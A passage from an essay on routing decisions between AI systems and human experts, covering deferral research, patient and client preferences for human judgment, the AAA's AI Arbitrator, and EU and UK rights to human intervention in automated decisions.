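| VinDr-CXR | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

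On Collab-CXR, the best router sent 38.2% of the questions to radiologists, either with or without the AI's output. Basic learning to defer, which has two options, did no better than the AI alone.

Only the first row uses real readings throughout. The two larger datasets contain no readings made with AI help, so Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI and its effect on the radiologists. Even in Collab-CXR, the mix of radiologists varied from one X-ray to the next, and the researchers pooled their readings into one composite reader. A hospital must assign X-rays to individual radiologists, who may differ from that composite and from each other.

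The best router for Collab-CXR was also very simple. It reached 97.5% when given only which finding was in question, and adding the X-ray did not help. Such a router makes the same choice for every patient, for example always sending one finding to a radiologist and always accepting the AI's answer on another. A radiologist would therefore still have to open every X-ray, and the hospital would save less of her time than the 38.2% figure suggests.

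The size of the improvement is also surprising, since the option that produced it was only 92.3% accurate when used for every case. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two-option router fitted accidental patterns in a small dataset, but did not test this. A hospital would want to see the result repeated with individual readers and new patients before relying on it.

Sun and colleagues' third option varies the help a radiologist gets. A router can also vary the number of readers. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, for example, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

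### Cases the machine cannot tell apart

A router usually has the same information as the machine. Suppose two bakers with identical accounts apply for a loan and each has been sued, but only one has a good explanation. A loan officer who talks to them can tell them apart. The router can send her both applications or neither, but it cannot pick out the one that would benefit from her attention.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give a way to find groups of cases like this. They call a group of cases indistinguishable to a set of models if every model's predictions have at most a negligible relationship with the outcomes inside the group, meaning that the covariance between each model's prediction *f*(*X*) and the outcome *Y* is at most a small number α in size. If an expert's judgments do vary with the outcomes there, she contributes something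 that none of the models can. The researchers prove that using her judgments within the group reduces the average squared error, compared with the best of the models, by at least four times the square of her covariance with the outcome, minus 2α.

Alur and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading models and three radiologists checked for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, the radiologists were about as accurate as the models. But on 148 of the X-rays, all eight models diagnosed a collapse. The paper's percentages for these X-rays correspond to the following counts.

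| Reader | Collapses found, of 106 | Patients without a collapse correctly cleared, of 42 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 41 |

The radiologists could see differences between these patients that the models missed. But letting the radiologists decide every case in the group would hardly have reduced errors, and it would have replaced some false alarms with missed collapses, which are probably worse. Combining their judgments with the models' predictions would be better. A patient in this group had a 72% chance of a collapse. If radiologist 1 said there was none, the chance fell to 49%, and if she said there was one, it rose to 79%. A clinic could use this difference to decide who needs another test. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so a doctor who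 had also examined the patients might have added more.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proposes that, before deciding how much of a task to automate, people check whether experts use information that no algorithm has. Comparing average accuracy cannot settle this. In another of Alur and colleagues' tests, volunteers looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had solved it. The best-performing set of volunteers was right 67.3% of the time and a model 72.2%, but the volunteers' guesses still helped predict success among photographs that the model scored alike.

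When people choose which cases to hand to the machine, as with the flight-booking agent, they can use what they know about a case but not information available only to the machine. Greenwood and colleagues prove that designing the best machine for such a user is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. A designer can instead keep retraining the machine on the cases users hand over. In simulations this often worked quite well, but it did not always find the best design.

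### People whose accuracy changes

Standard training treats a person's accuracy as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of normal mammograms in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning. If the radiologists' error rate on unusual scans in the 10,000-scan example rose from 8% to 22% by the end of a shift, they would be less accurate than the machine, and each scan sent to them would increase the expected number of errors.

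Mou and colleagues' router learns how an expert's accuracy typically changes over time and also receives the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each day and recovered less as the week went on. The pattern came from a study of real radiologists, but the researchers exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare. Taking time into account raised the system's score from 0.792 to 0.837. The score is the chance that the system ranks a random patient with a given finding above one without it, and guessing would score 0.5.

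They also tested the new router on real answers from three people who had labelled everyday pictures online. It improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In the simulated version of this task, withholding the record of right and wrong answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from information about the usual pattern. The record mattered more when the person departed from that pattern.

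Zhang and colleagues model tiredness as a result of workload instead of the time of day. In their simulations, a person first warms up and then becomes less accurate with each case she handles. In one example, her accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and eventually falls towards 70%. Sending her a borderline case in the morning therefore makes her slightly worse at a difficult one in the afternoon, so the router has to plan ahead. On tasks that included slides of colon tissue, their method was more accurate than the alternatives whatever share of the cases people handled. But they tested it only with simulated people, who did not recover during a session and were just as likely to err on an easy case as on a hard one.

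A router that adapts to the person can also keep using an outdated estimate of her accuracy. It estimates her accuracy only from the cases it sends her, so if it stops sending them after a bad afternoon, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. This matters even more if she is losing skill over years, since sending her fewer cases would also give her less practice. Mou and colleagues also warn that managers could use the records of right and wrong answers to monitor staff, and that taking cases away from a tired person reduces human oversight of the machine.

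### Bias in the deferred cases

People may judge the same case differently depending on which other cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that routers can considerably change the mix of cases people see. They tested three routers on a set of chest X-rays in which the rarer of two diagnoses made up 3.21% of the training examples. When set to defer about 10% of all cases to people, the routers deferred between 38% and 48% of the cases with the rarer diagnosis.

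The researchers then asked 226 people without special training to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 50% of the images for one group, 90% for another, and 10% for the third. Participants did worse on whichever type was more common. They classified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when most of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when few were.

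Earlier research on airport screening found the opposite pattern, that people tend to miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants were like students who doubt an answer because they have chosen the same letter several times in a row. After a long run of identical answers, participants in the unbalanced groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched. This analysis was exploratory, and participants received no feedback while they worked. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. Professionals might react differently, especially if someone told them, as the researchers recommend, that the deferred cases were unbalanced.

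A hospital that measures its radiologists on an ordinary mix of scans may therefore overestimate how well they will do on the deferred ones. In the 10,000-scan example, suppose the radiologists' error rate on unusual scans rose from 8% to 15% when they saw little else. With the router that finds 600 of these scans, total errors would rise from 218 to 260, the same as if the radiologists had read all 10,000 scans in the ordinary mix.

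Deferring to humans can also increase the harm from their prejudice. A lending model may be least certain about recent immigrants, who have short credit histories, so a router based on confidence would send many of their applications to loan officers, who may be prejudiced against them. To address this, Madras and colleagues add a penalty during training for differences in error rates between groups, which can lead the router to leave more of these applications with the machine. This works only if the training data show the officers' mistakes. A bank finds out whether an applicant would have repaid only if it makes the loan, so its records would not show the refusal of creditworthy immigrants as errors.

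## Why some clients want a human to decide

A router can factor in a patient's wish for a human reader, but how much weight that wish should get depends on the reason for it. A patient who wants a doctor because she thinks doctors make fewer mistakes has no reason to insist once the software makes fewer. But a patient who wants to explain herself, or to know whom to complain to, may still want a doctor however accurate the software becomes.

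*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, looked for it in ten experiments on health care. In one, 40% of people accepted a free diagnosis of their stress levels when a human would make it, compared with 26% when a computer would. In another, participants would pay more to switch from a machine to a comparable human than to switch the other way.

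### Doubts about accuracy

In three of the experiments, participants compared two providers, knowing how accurate each was, and rated which they preferred. One provider was always human, and the other was either a second human or a machine. Participants preferred the human when a human and a machine were equally accurate, but on average they preferred the machine when it was more accurate.

| Service | Machine slightly more accurate | Machine much more accurate |
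|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Triage of a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted medical AI even when it performed better than a human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer AI to humans, so long as the AI is better than the humans*, objected that the averages in those results show the opposite. Participants liked a more accurate machine less than they would have liked an equally accurate human, but on average they still chose it over the less accurate human. Their preference for a human over an equally accurate machine did not detectably change with the size of the machine's advantage.

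Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. In a compensatory decision, strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another. They cited an experiment in which participants chose among human and robotic providers that were accurate 81%, 84% or 87% of the time and charged $20, $40 or $60. Whether the provider was human mattered most, with accuracy a close second and price a distant third.

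That order depends on the ranges the researchers chose. If accuracy had ranged from 60% to 95%, it would presumably have mattered more. Participants disliked the robotic provider on average, but the standard deviation of that preference was much larger than its mean, so a fair number probably preferred the robotic provider.

A client can therefore accept a more accurate machine and still dislike the same things about it. But she has to believe that it is more accurate. The researchers gave the participants accuracy figures, whereas a patient seldom sees comparable figures for her doctor and the software. Her belief may also be easy to lose, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found earlier that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

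### The belief that one's own case is different

Longoni and colleagues traced the resistance to what they call *uniqueness neglect*, the concern that a machine will take less account of someone's particular characteristics and circumstances than a person would. Suppose the man who takes warfarin learns that the software picks the right dose more often than his doctor does. He may accept this and still think it doesn't apply to him, because he works nights and has always reacted strongly to medicines. He can't determine whether he is right from an average over other patients.

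Longoni and colleagues found that participants who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were considering care for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human who made the decision.

Clients' concern that software will overlook their circumstances is sometimes correct. If two bakers have each been sued, software that has only their accounts can't tell which of them has a good explanation. The concern can also be mistaken, because software may use more of a patient's history than a busy doctor has time to read. Better software would remove the concern only if clients could see that it takes their circumstances into account. But in the research, changing the machine's description changed how participants saw it, so a clinic might reassure its patients by calling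 its software personalised without improving it.

The concern also arises when a doctor uses AI. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine being the patient in four eye consultations. For one group, the doctor's AI only highlighted features of the images, while for another it also suggested a diagnosis. On 7-point scales, the group whose doctor received a suggested diagnosis trusted the decisions less (5.00 compared with 5.37) and felt more strongly that their uniqueness had been neglected (3.24 compared with 2.93).

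A second experiment, with 570 people, found the same differences when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor assessed the images first. Patients seem to want evidence that the doctor has formed a judgment of their case. Recording a doctor's reading before she sees the output may therefore reassure patients, if they are told about it, as well as helping the hospital check her overrides.

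### An experiment with savings-bank customers

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how human involvement affects financial advice and the people who receive it. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks and used real personal loans with known outcomes from an online lending platform. An AI used seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the loan's purpose, to predict whether the borrower would default. Its predictions were correct for 73% of the loans in a test set.

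In September 2021, the bank had 27 of its advisers each rate the risk of ten loans and recommend whether to invest, first unaided and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. The advisers adjusted their answers towards the AI's but kept much of their own opinion. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases, and their risk ratings differed from the AI's by an average of 0.93 steps on a seven-step scale. The recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

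The researchers then recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. Each customer had €100 for each of ten loans and chose whether to invest it, once before receiving advice and once after. Some customers, drawn by lottery, received the actual result of one of their decisions. The researchers assigned customers at random to three groups:

- The first received the AI's advice.
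- The second received the advice that bankers working with the AI had most often given, and learned that a banker and an AI had produced it.
- The third received the same advice as the second, but the researchers mentioned only the banker.

For these ten loans, the bankers' advice differed from the AI's on two recommendations and six risk ratings. The bankers' recommendations were no more accurate, as each set was right about seven loans, but customers followed them more often. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker had taken part and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the customers and the advice. It was 21 points for the riskier loans and a statistically insignificant 9 points for the safer ones. Not mentioning the AI made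 no significant difference.

Customers earned more by following the advice, because it was right more often than not. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved than with the AI alone. They calculated this from the logarithms of the payoffs, which give heavy losses a lot of weight, so it is not the average gain in euros.

The field experiment left some doubt about the cause because the researchers described the advisers differently, so they ran a smaller online experiment in 2024, with 87 participants in the analysis. Everyone received identical advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. After adjustment, participants still followed the advice about 7 points more when a banker had taken part.

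Among people who were unsure of their own decisions, the banker's involvement increased emotional trust, which is roughly how comfortable someone feels relying on an adviser. The preference for involving a banker did not come from a belief that bankers were more accurate. Before learning the figure, participants had guessed on average that a banker would be right less than 70% of the time. A more accurate machine therefore might not remove this preference.

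Such trust can also harm clients. Yang and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on poor advice because a human took part. The customers could see that a banker had been involved, but not how carefully she had considered each loan. A bank whose advisers approve the AI's output without reading it might therefore gain the same trust.

### Being heard

The savings-bank customers received written advice and did not discuss it with the banker, but the baker whose supplier sued her wants to tell the bank that the flour never arrived. If she only wants the bank to consider this, she needs a process that can use the information, which doesn't have to involve a person. A conversational AI could ask about the lawsuit and use her answer.

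But someone who pleads often wants an exception, and only a person with discretion can make one. A loan officer bound by a fixed cut-off can't, although the baker may not realise this while the officer listens sympathetically.

*Exploring Primary Care Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Mundzic, Bogdanffy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six interview studies of 170 patients in the United States, Canada and Denmark. The patients saw benefits in AI, but they wanted to keep their own choices and have clinicians oversee the AI. In one study, patients with diabetes said that seeing a doctor in person was important for an emotional connection and that body language was hard to assess in a virtual appointment. These complaints were about remote appointments with human doctors, so having a human decide does not guarantee that a patient will feel heard. The interviews took place between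 2019 and early 2022, and none of the studies specifically asked about chatbots like ChatGPT.

Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, studied a chatbot with 36 patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin who were about to have a hip replaced. A doctor explained the operation and then answered the first 12 patients' questions directly. For the next 12, the doctor typed the questions into ChatGPT and read its answers aloud. For the last 12, the doctor did the same with a version that also had the hospital's own information.

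The patients asked 20 questions in the first group, 39 in the second and 52 in the third. Those in the third group felt better informed after the chatbot answered than before. The researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random. A doctor was also present throughout, so patients might be less open with a machine alone. Still, adding a machine to the conversation did not seem to discourage patients from asking questions.

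### Someone to blame or appeal to

An investor who loses money on a banker's advice can put part of the blame on the banker. Yang and colleagues asked participants in an online experiment who was responsible for the investment decisions. Those advised by a banker with an AI were about 14 percentage points more likely to hold the adviser at least partly responsible than those advised by the AI alone, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. These participants made the final decisions themselves. Blame may matter more to people who have decisions made for them, such as a patient whose doctor chose the dose or a borrower refused by a bank.

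A more accurate system reduces the number of people who need to appeal, but those who do have just as much reason to want a person to review their case. If a lender's error rate falls from 4% to 1%, 100 of every 10,000 applicants receive a wrong decision instead of 400. Those 100 may even find it harder to win an appeal, because staff who know the system is right 99% of the time have more reason to assume a complaint is unfounded.

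A second, independent system could catch some of these errors. But an applicant who thinks the bank's rules themselves are unfair needs to reach someone with the authority to change them or make an exception. More accurate predictions do not give her that access, which is one argument for the legal rights to human intervention that some countries provide.

### Being judged by a person

A client may also value a human decision for its own sake. Parents in a custody dispute might want a judge who can understand what it would mean to lose a child, even if a statistical model could better predict how the child would fare with each of them. It may also be unclear what a "more accurate" decision would be, because the court is partly deciding what is fair, and later events can't show whether its decision was fair.

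The hip patients gave some evidence of a preference like this. Donner and colleagues asked them to choose between significantly better information from an AI, without any contact with a doctor, and poorer information from a doctor. All three groups preferred the doctor on average, and their preference did not change during the consultation, whether or not they had used the chatbot. The averages ranged from 0.58 to 2.33, where 1 meant a slight preference and 2 a moderate one, though the researchers call the preference strong.

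The question was about receiving information, not about who decides. It also didn't separate the reasons people might prefer a doctor, who offers conversation, reassurance and someone to hold responsible. To isolate the value of being judged by a person, researchers would have to offer people two processes with the same accuracy, opportunity to speak and right of appeal, and vary only who decides.

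### When people prefer the machine

Other experiments have found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) called it *algorithm appreciation*. In their experiments, people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, for example when estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph or forecasting how popular a song would be.

A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* offers a partial explanation. People generally preferred human advice in studies where they had to decide whether to accept it, but showed no significant preference in studies where they evaluated advice as bystanders. Someone might rate an AI's health plan as highly as a human's and still be more likely to adopt the human's.

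The preference for human advice was also weaker when a decision felt psychologically distant, for example because it had little personal relevance. This may explain the findings of Logg and her co-authors better than the distinction between acting and watching does. Their participants did use the advice, but a wrong guess about a stranger's weight would hardly affect them.

People may also avoid a human adviser because they fear being judged. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by So, Sussman and Yang. In one, 965 participants imagined having a problem such as a large credit-card debt. Some were told that the cause was beyond their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, while others were told that it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most preferred to explain the problem to a human, except when the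 cause was embarrassing. In another experiment, with 744 participants, describing the AI as highly skilled also made people more likely to choose it.

In the third experiment, participants described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own, and earned more if they disclosed more. They offered justifications 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% of the time when writing to an AI. People apparently feel a greater need to defend themselves to someone who might think badly of them. A human's opinion could help the baker, who has a good explanation, but someone who has gambled away her savings may be more honest with an AI. An applicant who expects a loan officer to be prejudiced against her has another reason to prefer an AI.

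Longoni and colleagues had also suggested that patients might prefer an algorithm for stigmatised conditions such as sexually transmitted diseases. As So points out, this advantage disappears if clients fear that a human will read what they told the AI. If a bank used a chatbot to collect embarrassing details for a loan officer, it would have to tell applicants, and some of them would probably disclose less.

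### What people say and what they do

*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey that asked 524 American adults which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. About 63% chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, 27% a doctor who diagnoses first and then confirms with AI, and 8% an AI whose diagnosis a doctor reviews. The respondents came from a commercial panel and were not representative of the country, since about two-thirds were men and only 4% were under 30.

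Asking people for their favourite arrangement can make a weak preference look strong. A respondent who slightly prefers a doctor working alone counts the same as one who would refuse any AI. The answers also depend on which options are offered. Kirchberger cites other large American studies in which the public split almost evenly between a human specialist and an "AI clinic".

Differences in behaviour tend to be smaller than the survey suggests. Take-up of the stress diagnosis was 14 percentage points lower when a computer was to make it, but most people also declined a diagnosis by a human. The savings-bank customers followed the AI's advice on about two-thirds of the loans where the two sets of advice agreed. Schaffernak and colleagues' participants trusted a decision less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis, but they were not significantly less willing to follow the doctor's advice (5.42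 compared with 5.62 on a 7-point scale). These ratings measure only intentions, because none of the participants had an eye disease to treat.

Clients may also accept a decision made by AI even if they would prefer a human to decide. A patient who would rather see a doctor, for example, may accept the software's diagnosis to avoid a long wait. So if few patients object to a clinic's AI, its managers can't conclude that the others are content with it. They also can't conclude from a survey like Kirchberger's that most of their patients would leave.

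### Whether preferences are changing

Unfamiliarity may not be the main reason some clients resist AI, since many who use it still rely more on professionals. The Next Web's *AI loses out to human wealth managers when the money actually moves* reports on a survey of 9,993 wealthy investors in ten markets, which the polling company Ipsos conducted for the bank HSBC in January and February 2026. Although 73% used AI for finance, 62% said professionals were still their main source of investment ideas. Only 12% named AI as the single most influential factor in their decisions.

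In the United Arab Emirates, where 83% of investors used AI for finance, 34% said professionals had the most influence on their final decision and 13% said AI did. HSBC presents its findings as evidence that clients use AI to explore and then want a "trusted human checkpoint". The bank sells human advice and was introducing an AI system to brief its advisers before they met clients, so this conclusion suits its business. More than half of the UAE investors named neither professionals nor AI as the greatest influence, so the figures are also weak evidence that a human adviser makes the final decision.

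EMARKETER's *Consumers who know a lot about AI are less trusting* describes a survey of 1,762 American adults in which people who were more familiar with AI were more likely to mistrust a diagnosis their doctor had made with its help. They may know more about its errors, or they may differ from other people in ways unrelated to AI. Surveys taken at a single time can't separate these explanations. The hip patients answered the same question several times, but only within a single consultation, which is too short to show how years of use would change their answers.

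In the two savings-bank experiments, the banker's involvement made a difference of 15.5 points in 2021 and 7 points in 2024, but Yang and colleagues found that the gap between the two results was not statistically significant. The later participants were also younger, and the researchers recruited them online instead of in a bank and gave them more uniform descriptions of the advisers, so the experiments don't show whether preferences changed. To find out whether preferences change with use, a bank or clinic would have to follow the same clients for several years and record how often they ask for a human, including after the AI has made a mistake in their own case.

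## Letting clients choose

No single arrangement will suit all clients, because they differ so much in whether they want a human to decide. An organisation can let each client choose. The usual ways of doing this differ mainly in what happens to a client who doesn't choose.

| Rule | What a client gets by doing nothing | What a client must do to get a human |
|---|---|---|
| Opting in to the machine | A human decision | Nothing |
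| Opting out of the machine | A machine decision | Object beforehand |
| Appeal | A machine decision | Ask for a review afterwards |
| Paid human service | A machine decision | Pay extra |

Appeals cost the organisation least, because only dissatisfied clients ask for them. But the client has to suspect that something went wrong. A borrower knows that the bank refused her, whereas a patient whose scan the software wrongly cleared has no reason to complain until she falls ill. Appeals therefore suit lending better than screening. Even in lending, they correct only wrongful refusals, since nobody appeals against a loan that the bank should have refused.

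### What the default decides

Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 patients who should read their scans. Two hundred choose software, 100 insist on a radiologist and 700 never return the form. With the same patients and the same preferences, the software reads 200 scans if patients have to opt in to it and 900 if they have to opt out.

People tend to leave defaults alone, even on serious matters. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When participants had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% stayed in. When they had to choose with no default, 79% agreed. In that experiment, the opt-out result was much closer than the opt-in result to what people chose when they had to decide.

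A hospital could likewise tell a sample of its patients how accurate each reader is and how long each takes, then ask them to choose without a default. The majority's choice would be a reasonable default for other patients, unless the minority stood to lose much more, for example because the software was unreliable for patients with a rare condition.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator settle it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers such cases, launched an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service was limited to two-party construction disputes that could be decided from documents alone. The AAA had trained the system on earlier construction awards,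 more than 1,500 of them according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026).

The limits exclude most of what makes a dispute hard to judge on paper. Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, reports that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts. According to the AAA's *Release Notes*, the platform also handles only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California. A builder could sensibly use it to claim the last $40,000 of a contract from a customer, but not if the case depends on whether the customer lied in a meeting.

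Both parties must agree before an AI drafts the decision in their arbitration, because an arbitrator's authority comes from their consent. A contract that names the American Arbitration Association (AAA) commits them to arbitration, but not to an AI draft. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a builder with a claim against a customer files it and pays $2,500, and the customer has ten business days to agree to the AI-led process. If the customer declines, the builder gets the money back and the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration. Either side can therefore insist on human arbitration, which is the default.

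The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) left it unclear whether a customer who ignored the notice would end up in the AI process, because the timetable for submissions began once the customer responded or the deadline for responding passed. The rules of February 2026 start the timetable only after the customer has agreed. Once both parties have agreed, they can leave only together, though the AAA can remove a case that does not fit the platform.

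The parties then take turns to submit their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties correct any mistakes. They can also comment on its summary of the whole case, including the main issues and a timeline. The AI then analyses the issues and drafts an award, but only the human arbitrator sees the analysis and draft before the award is final, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. A party can therefore correct the AI's account of its arguments, but not the AI's reasoning from those arguments to the result.

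The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the award, which is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the arbitrator can correct clerical and arithmetic errors but cannot reconsider the decision. The parties may agree at the start that the award will only be advisory.

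The AAA's descriptions of who decides do not quite match. On its page, it tells prospective users that the AI does not make case decisions on its own, but under its rules both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". In Liu and Liu's terms, this is human-confirmed execution. The parties are choosing whether their human arbitrator starts from an AI draft, and an arbitrator who does may be slower to notice what the draft left out. The AAA could check whether arbitrators' review is only nominal by recording how often they change the draft's result and by having other arbitrators decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the draft.

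Few parties took up the offer at first. The AI Arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides must agree to use it. If three in ten parties were willing, and one side's willingness didn't depend on the other's, both would be willing in only 9% of disputes.

The AAA has since opened the service to two-party, documents-only commercial disputes. It advertises decisions 20–25% faster and savings of 35–45%, which it calls early results, but does not say how many cases have been completed. Quinn Emanuel had already reported the same figures while noting that no awards had been issued, so they probably began as projections or test results. A Canadian provider, ADR Chambers (2026), launched a similar service for small disputes in August. Its AI decides the dispute for a fixed fee, and a human arbitrator confirms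 that the reasoning is sound before releasing the decision.

Agreement to AI arbitration means less when one side writes the contract, since companies could put consent in the standard terms that customers and employees accept unread. Horton (2024) argues that companies and arbitration providers have strong financial reasons to automate debt-collection and employment disputes, partly because lawyers have begun to file hundreds of similar claims at once. The AAA's service does not currently cover such cases. Legislators may also limit what parties can agree to. By February 2026, California had moved closer to prohibiting arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

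### The legal right to a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The default is therefore a human decision, but for many loans and other contracts Article 22 in effect gives people a right to appeal an automated one.

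The word "solely" means that organisations could avoid the rule by having a person sign whatever the machine recommends. European data protection authorities closed part of this loophole with guidance that requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

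The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. SCHUFA had only made the prediction, but the Court looked at who settled the outcome in practice. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so it is less clear whether the score still counts as the decision if an officer reads every file carefully and agrees with it in 95% of cases.

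A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out how the organisation reached it. In February 2025 the same Court ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The case concerned an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which applies from November 2026, is broader. It gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off on the result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The existing text applies unless the European Parliament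 and the member states adopt a change.

Britain has already replaced the general restriction in its version with permission subject to safeguards, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software decide a loan, as long as it tells applicants about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, so it covers most clinics. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so in principle a rubber stamp does not count.

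### Whether there should be such a right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which deals mainly with decisions by the state, the law professor Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a human decide. He considers four possible grounds for the right and finds none sufficient. Accuracy does not justify it, because people also make mistakes, often more than machines do. The wish to take part and hear reasons does not justify it either, since many human officials offer neither and an automated process can be designed to offer both. Human judgment relies on generalisations too, so Huq also rejects the objection that machines treat individuals as members of a group. Finally, he argues that a right held by one individual is poorly suited to preventing harm to society at large. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account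 of due process, privacy and equality.

His argument is strongest against people who want a human because they expect fewer errors. If the reviewer resembles Blum, who introduced more errors than she corrected, a right to human review makes the average client worse off. Money spent on testing the software would protect all clients, including those who never appeal.

Calibration alone would not protect the baker, however. A model is calibrated if, among the applicants to whom it gives a 10% risk of default, about 10% do default. If a tenth of all applicants default, a model that gives everyone a 10% risk is calibrated, even though it does not distinguish between any of them. Huq's proposed right requires more than calibration, but no test of a model's accuracy requires a bank to consider a fact that the model cannot receive, such as the fact that the baker's flour never arrived.

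Human judgment can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. Software fails this condition because, unlike a juror, it could never be a defendant. This is a good reason to keep people in criminal trials, but a weaker one for having them set overdraft limits, and it does not support a reviewer who signs without reading. A right to appeal to someone who can hear new facts and make an exception answers the baker's complaint without requiring a human to decide every loan, though who would pay for that person remains unsettled.

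### The cost of keeping a human available

Suppose a human service has fixed costs of $200,000 a year and 1,000 clients, who pay $200 each. If 800 switch to AI, the other 200 have to pay $1,000 each. Some of them will refuse, which raises the price again for those who remain, and the service may close even though nobody decided to close it.

The human service can close even if it is worth more to clients than it costs. Imagine that it costs $200,000 to run and has 200 remaining clients, of whom 100 would pay up to $1,500 each and 100 up to $700. Together they value the service at $220,000, but no single price would cover its costs. At $1,000 each, the second group would leave, and the first group would then have to pay $2,000 each, more than the service is worth to them.

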